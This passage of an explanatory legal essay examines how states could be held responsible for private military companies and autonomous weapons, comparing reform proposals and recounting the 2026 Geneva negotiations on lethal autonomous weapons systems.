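The test might also discourage supervision. If a ministry sends officers to a company's planning meetings to keep the company away from villages, it could become responsible for everything the company does in the campaign, but it would not if it only paid the company.

### A treaty on state responsibility

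A convention based on the International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility would be the natural place for a new control test. In 2001 the Commission advised the General Assembly to take note of the Articles and consider a treaty conference later. The Assembly has returned to the question every three years since 2004 but has not called a conference. In the latest debate, in late 2025, opponents of a convention again feared that negotiators would reopen accepted rules.

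That fear is reasonable, because courts already apply many of the Articles as custom, including against states that might never ratify a convention. If a conference produced a text that only 60 states joined, the rest could argue that its rules bound only members. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties gives some reassurance, since the United States has never ratified it but accepts much of it as custom. But US officials already maintain that some of the ILC Articles go beyond custom, and a conference would give every government a chance to name the ones it dislikes.

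A conference could also adopt the strict control test, which would hurt claimants, because that test suits any government that supports armed groups abroad. A narrower agreement on military companies seems more useful for the companies' victims.

### Responsibility for all hired force

A simpler rule would make a state responsible for any force it pays others to use, regardless of who controls the operation. In the invented case of the company that attacked vehicles on a rebel supply road, even the ministry that only asked the company to "secure the road" would be responsible for the strikes on the farmer's truck and the minibus, so a vague contract would no longer protect it. The rule would apply whether or not national law had empowered the company, which Article 5 requires.

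The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 has a similar rule, under which states bear international responsibility for their national activities in space, whether government agencies or private companies carry them out. In 2010, a UN group of experts on mercenaries proposed an equally broad rule for military companies in a draft convention. It would have made each party responsible for the military and security activities of companies registered or operating in its jurisdiction, including those it had not hired. *Bloody Battlefields, Clean Hands?* would reach a narrower result without a treaty, by reading an inherent-function standard into Article 5.

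The main objection is that the rule would cover too much, because ministries hire armed people for many ordinary jobs. A state would be responsible for an office guard who panicked and shot a visitor, even if it had chosen and supervised the firm carefully. Supporters could limit the rule to combat, detention and policing, but governments would then argue over those definitions, as lawyers already do under Article 5. There is also little sign that governments want the rule, and it goes against what states agreed in the Montreux Document.

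The rule also depends on proof of who did the hiring, which is missing in the case of the Colombian fighters in Sudan.

### A ban on outsourcing combat

The 2010 draft would also have barred states from delegating "inherently state functions", including combat, taking prisoners, espionage, and police powers such as arrest and the interrogation of detainees.

A ban on hiring the company would avoid the problem of attribution, because the breach would be the decision to hire, which a state organ makes. A claimant would need the contract, or other proof of what the state had hired the company to do, but would not have to show who controlled a particular strike. To get compensation, the claimant would still have to show that the hiring led to the deaths, which should be fairly easy if the company was there only because of the contract.

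Some governments would refuse a ban, especially those like Haiti's whose police cannot defeat armed groups alone. Under a ban, such a government would have to wait for foreign troops, go without help, or enlist the contractors in its own forces. Supporters of a ban might count enlistment as a success, because the contractors' conduct would then be attributed to the state under Article 4.

Autonomous weapons would make the ban harder to draft. If "combat" means firing a weapon, a company could avoid the ban by loading the target profile and letting a soldier press the button. If it includes choosing the profile, the ban might cover a software supplier whose engineers adjust a targeting system during a campaign.

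### The Human Rights Council's working group

In 2010 the UN Human Rights Council set up a working group, open to all states, to consider a binding treaty on private military companies. Thirty-two members voted in favour, including China and Russia, though Russia later paid the private military company Wagner. Twelve voted against, including the United States and Britain. They thought guidance such as the Montreux Document and industry codes of conduct were a better approach.

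The group had not agreed on a treaty by 2017, when the Council replaced it with a new group. Its task is to write the content of a regulatory framework without deciding in advance whether it will be binding. The Council renewed this mandate in 2020 and 2023, for three years each time, and the new group has worked through several drafts. States have still not agreed on a treaty, sixteen years after the experts' draft convention.

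American participation would matter because many of the largest companies are American, but President Trump withdrew the United States from the Council's work in 2025.

### Strict liability for autonomous weapons

In a 2016 article, *War Torts*, the American law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed making states strictly liable for autonomous weapons, which means they would have to pay for harm without proof of fault. She argued that such a weapon could seriously violate the law of war without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly. No one would then be guilty of a war crime, but under strict liability the state would still have to pay. She compared this with the Industrial Revolution, when new machines caused accidents that criminal law did not address, and modern tort law developed.

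In a 2022 article with the same main title, Crootof went further and proposed that states pay for civilian harm in armed conflict whether or not the attack was lawful. If the strike on the farmer's truck in the road case was a reasonable mistake, Pacholska and others would say that it broke no rule, so his family might get nothing under the 2016 proposal but would be compensated under the 2022 one.

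Space law again offers a precedent. Under a 1972 convention, a launching state is absolutely liable for damage that its space object causes on the ground, which means the injured state does not have to prove carelessness. In 1978 a Soviet satellite, Cosmos 954, scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. The Soviet Union paid 3 million Canadian dollars, about half of what Canada had claimed.

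Strict liability for autonomous weapons alone could make an army pay more even if it makes fewer errors. Suppose two armies each carry out 1,000 strikes. One uses autonomous drones and hits the wrong target 20 times. The other uses human pilots and hits the wrong target 40 times, but 30 of those were reasonable mistakes and therefore lawful. The first army would have to pay for 20 strikes and the second for only 10. Crootof's 2022 proposal avoids this because it does not depend on the weapon. But states would then have to compensate civilians on the enemy's side for harm that the law of war permits, and few are likely to accept that.

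Strict liability only removes the need to prove fault, so it also would not connect a company to a state. The 1972 convention deals with this by counting a state that procures a launch as a launching state. A treaty on autonomous weapons could similarly make the state that procures an operation liable for the harm it causes.

### Logs, audits and a named commander

The other proposals would help little if claimants could not prove what happened. A contract could require the company to record each release of an autonomous weapon, including the software version, target profile, area, hours and video. It could also give auditors access and name the official who must approve each release. An outside body would have to hold a copy of the records in case the company dissolved.

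The United States set a precedent in October 2007, after the Nisour Square shootings, when Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice ordered government agents to ride with Blackwater's convoys and had cameras installed in the vehicles and radio traffic recorded. The Montreux Document also recommends that states monitor the companies they hire.

However, a ministry that wants to hide its role will not write such a contract, and a careful ministry that writes one would be creating evidence against its own state, as in the road case. Governments could counter this by making the records compulsory and penalizing their absence. For example, a treaty could require courts to presume that the state ordered the strike if the records are missing. The International Court of Justice set a partial precedent when it placed a burden of proof on Uganda as an occupier.

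Home states could act without a treaty. The US State Department, for example, could make logs and audits a condition of export licences like the one it gave Vectus.

The following table compares what each change might have achieved in three real cases, assuming that the states concerned had accepted it beforehand:

| Change | Haiti, for Vectus's drone strikes | Russia, for Wagner's killings in Mali | The UAE, for the Colombian fighters in Sudan |
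|---|---|---|---|
| Overall control | Contractors' strikes would probably be Haiti's acts | Claimant must prove that Russia helped to plan the campaign | Claimant must prove Emirati support and planning |
| Responsibility for hired force | Contractors' strikes would be Haiti's acts | Little help if Mali did the hiring | Claimant must prove that officials did the hiring |
| Ban on outsourcing combat | The contract would be a breach if it covers strikes | Little help if Mali did the hiring | Claimant must prove that officials did the hiring |
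| Strict liability for autonomous weapons | No effect, because a person flies each drone | No effect | No effect |
| Compulsory records | Could show who chose each target | Little help if Mali did the hiring | Little help while the UAE denies any role |

The changes would help most where the government admits that it hired a company.

### The Geneva text on autonomous weapons

The most active negotiations concern autonomous weapons and take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026, its Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems had to formulate elements of an "instrument" without deciding whether it would be binding. The group met formally for 30 days and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

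Paragraph 25 of the report, quoted in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that, operating together, can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Earlier drafts required the parts to be functionally integrated. The chair thought the new wording meant the same, but the article argues that it could also cover parts of a loose network that may feed data into an attack. If so, sensors or analysis software sold by a company might count as part of a weapon and need a legal review.

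The chair, Robert in den Bosch, described the adopted elements on human control and responsibility to a preparatory meeting later in September. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, they include a requirement for human judgement and control to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict, ways to exercise that control, and measures on responsibility and accountability.

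A draft of December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), shows how the experts had worded these subjects. Under that draft, "context-appropriate human judgement and control" was needed, and states were to ensure it through measures such as these:

- Operating the weapons under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations.
- Limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, so that those responsible can anticipate and control the effects.
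- Preventing the system from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention.
- Making sure that people can deactivate the system in time, or that it can disable or destroy itself.
- Keeping the system to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

The draft provided that states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible for their decisions at all times, because "responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines". States would have to prevent and suppress violations committed by people or on territory under their jurisdiction, and have internal procedures for investigating incidents.

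The draft does not mention companies, contractors or other private operators. In den Bosch announced no such addition when he listed his late changes on 3 September, or when he presented the adopted report. Some of the general wording would still help. A state that let a company release autonomous weapons outside any chain of command would be ignoring one of the listed measures, and a state would have to suppress violations by the company's staff. But these duties concern the state's own conduct and would not make the company's strikes acts of the state.

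The late changes mostly weakened the text. On 3 September, according to another automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair removed a paragraph because some delegations thought the word "shall" implied a treaty, while "should" might weaken existing obligations. The Austrian delegate regretted the removal and said the paragraph dealt with manufacturing, among other things. It was probably based on a provision in the December draft against making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that no one could use lawfully, which would have covered a transfer to a military company. The chair also cut back a paragraph near the end of the text to avoid "interfering in internal matters", which probably weakened the duty to investigate.

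Armenia wanted the text to address the transfer and diversion of autonomous weapons. In resolution 80/57, the UN General Assembly had mentioned the risk that they would spread to "unauthorized recipients and non-State actors". A company working for a ministry would usually be an authorised recipient, so a rule on diversion might not cover it.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had asked for stronger limits. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and allowing others to be used only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. It gave the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time but is back in civilian use when a weapon strikes it. The limit on objects would probably have ruled out attacks on ordinary supply trucks in the road case, whoever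 released the drones. The ICRC also warned that police forces might use weapons that target people, which is relevant to campaigns like Haiti's.

### What the review conference decided

The treaty's parties held their review conference in Geneva in November 2026. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that it ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The parties decide by consensus, so opposition from states including the United States and Russia was enough to block the mandate. Instead, they gave the experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument. The parties will decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework only after the experts finish drafting.

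This goes further than the experts' earlier task, which was only to formulate elements. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called it a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate. In September, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) had described the adopted text as a sufficient basis for negotiations.

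*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, from Stop Killer Robots, describes all 98 as supporters, but JURIST describes the same count as states "supporting or open to" negotiating an instrument. Even on the broader reading, most participating governments wanted binding rules or would consider them. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the group that wanted a binding protocol.

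At the September meeting, Russia's delegate said that international law fully applies to weapons that use AI and that he saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. He accepted that human control is important for compliance but wanted each state to choose the form that control takes. He also said that these weapons have great advantages and could significantly reduce the negative effects of their use. The United States preferred voluntary norms to immediate treaty prohibitions.

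Their position has some support in the rules on attribution, which already cover an army's own autonomous weapons. A treaty that the main military powers refused to join would also do little to restrain them. The Austrian delegate objected that without common rules, differing national interpretations could undermine the law. In March, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had argued that responsibility means something only if people have meaningful control over the weapons. If every state may choose its own form of control, a government could decide that a contract with a company is sufficient control.

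In 2027 and 2028, the experts could still add a rule that a company operating an autonomous weapon for a state must do so under that state's chain of command, and that the state is responsible for what the company does with the weapon. Any of the 128 parties could block the addition.
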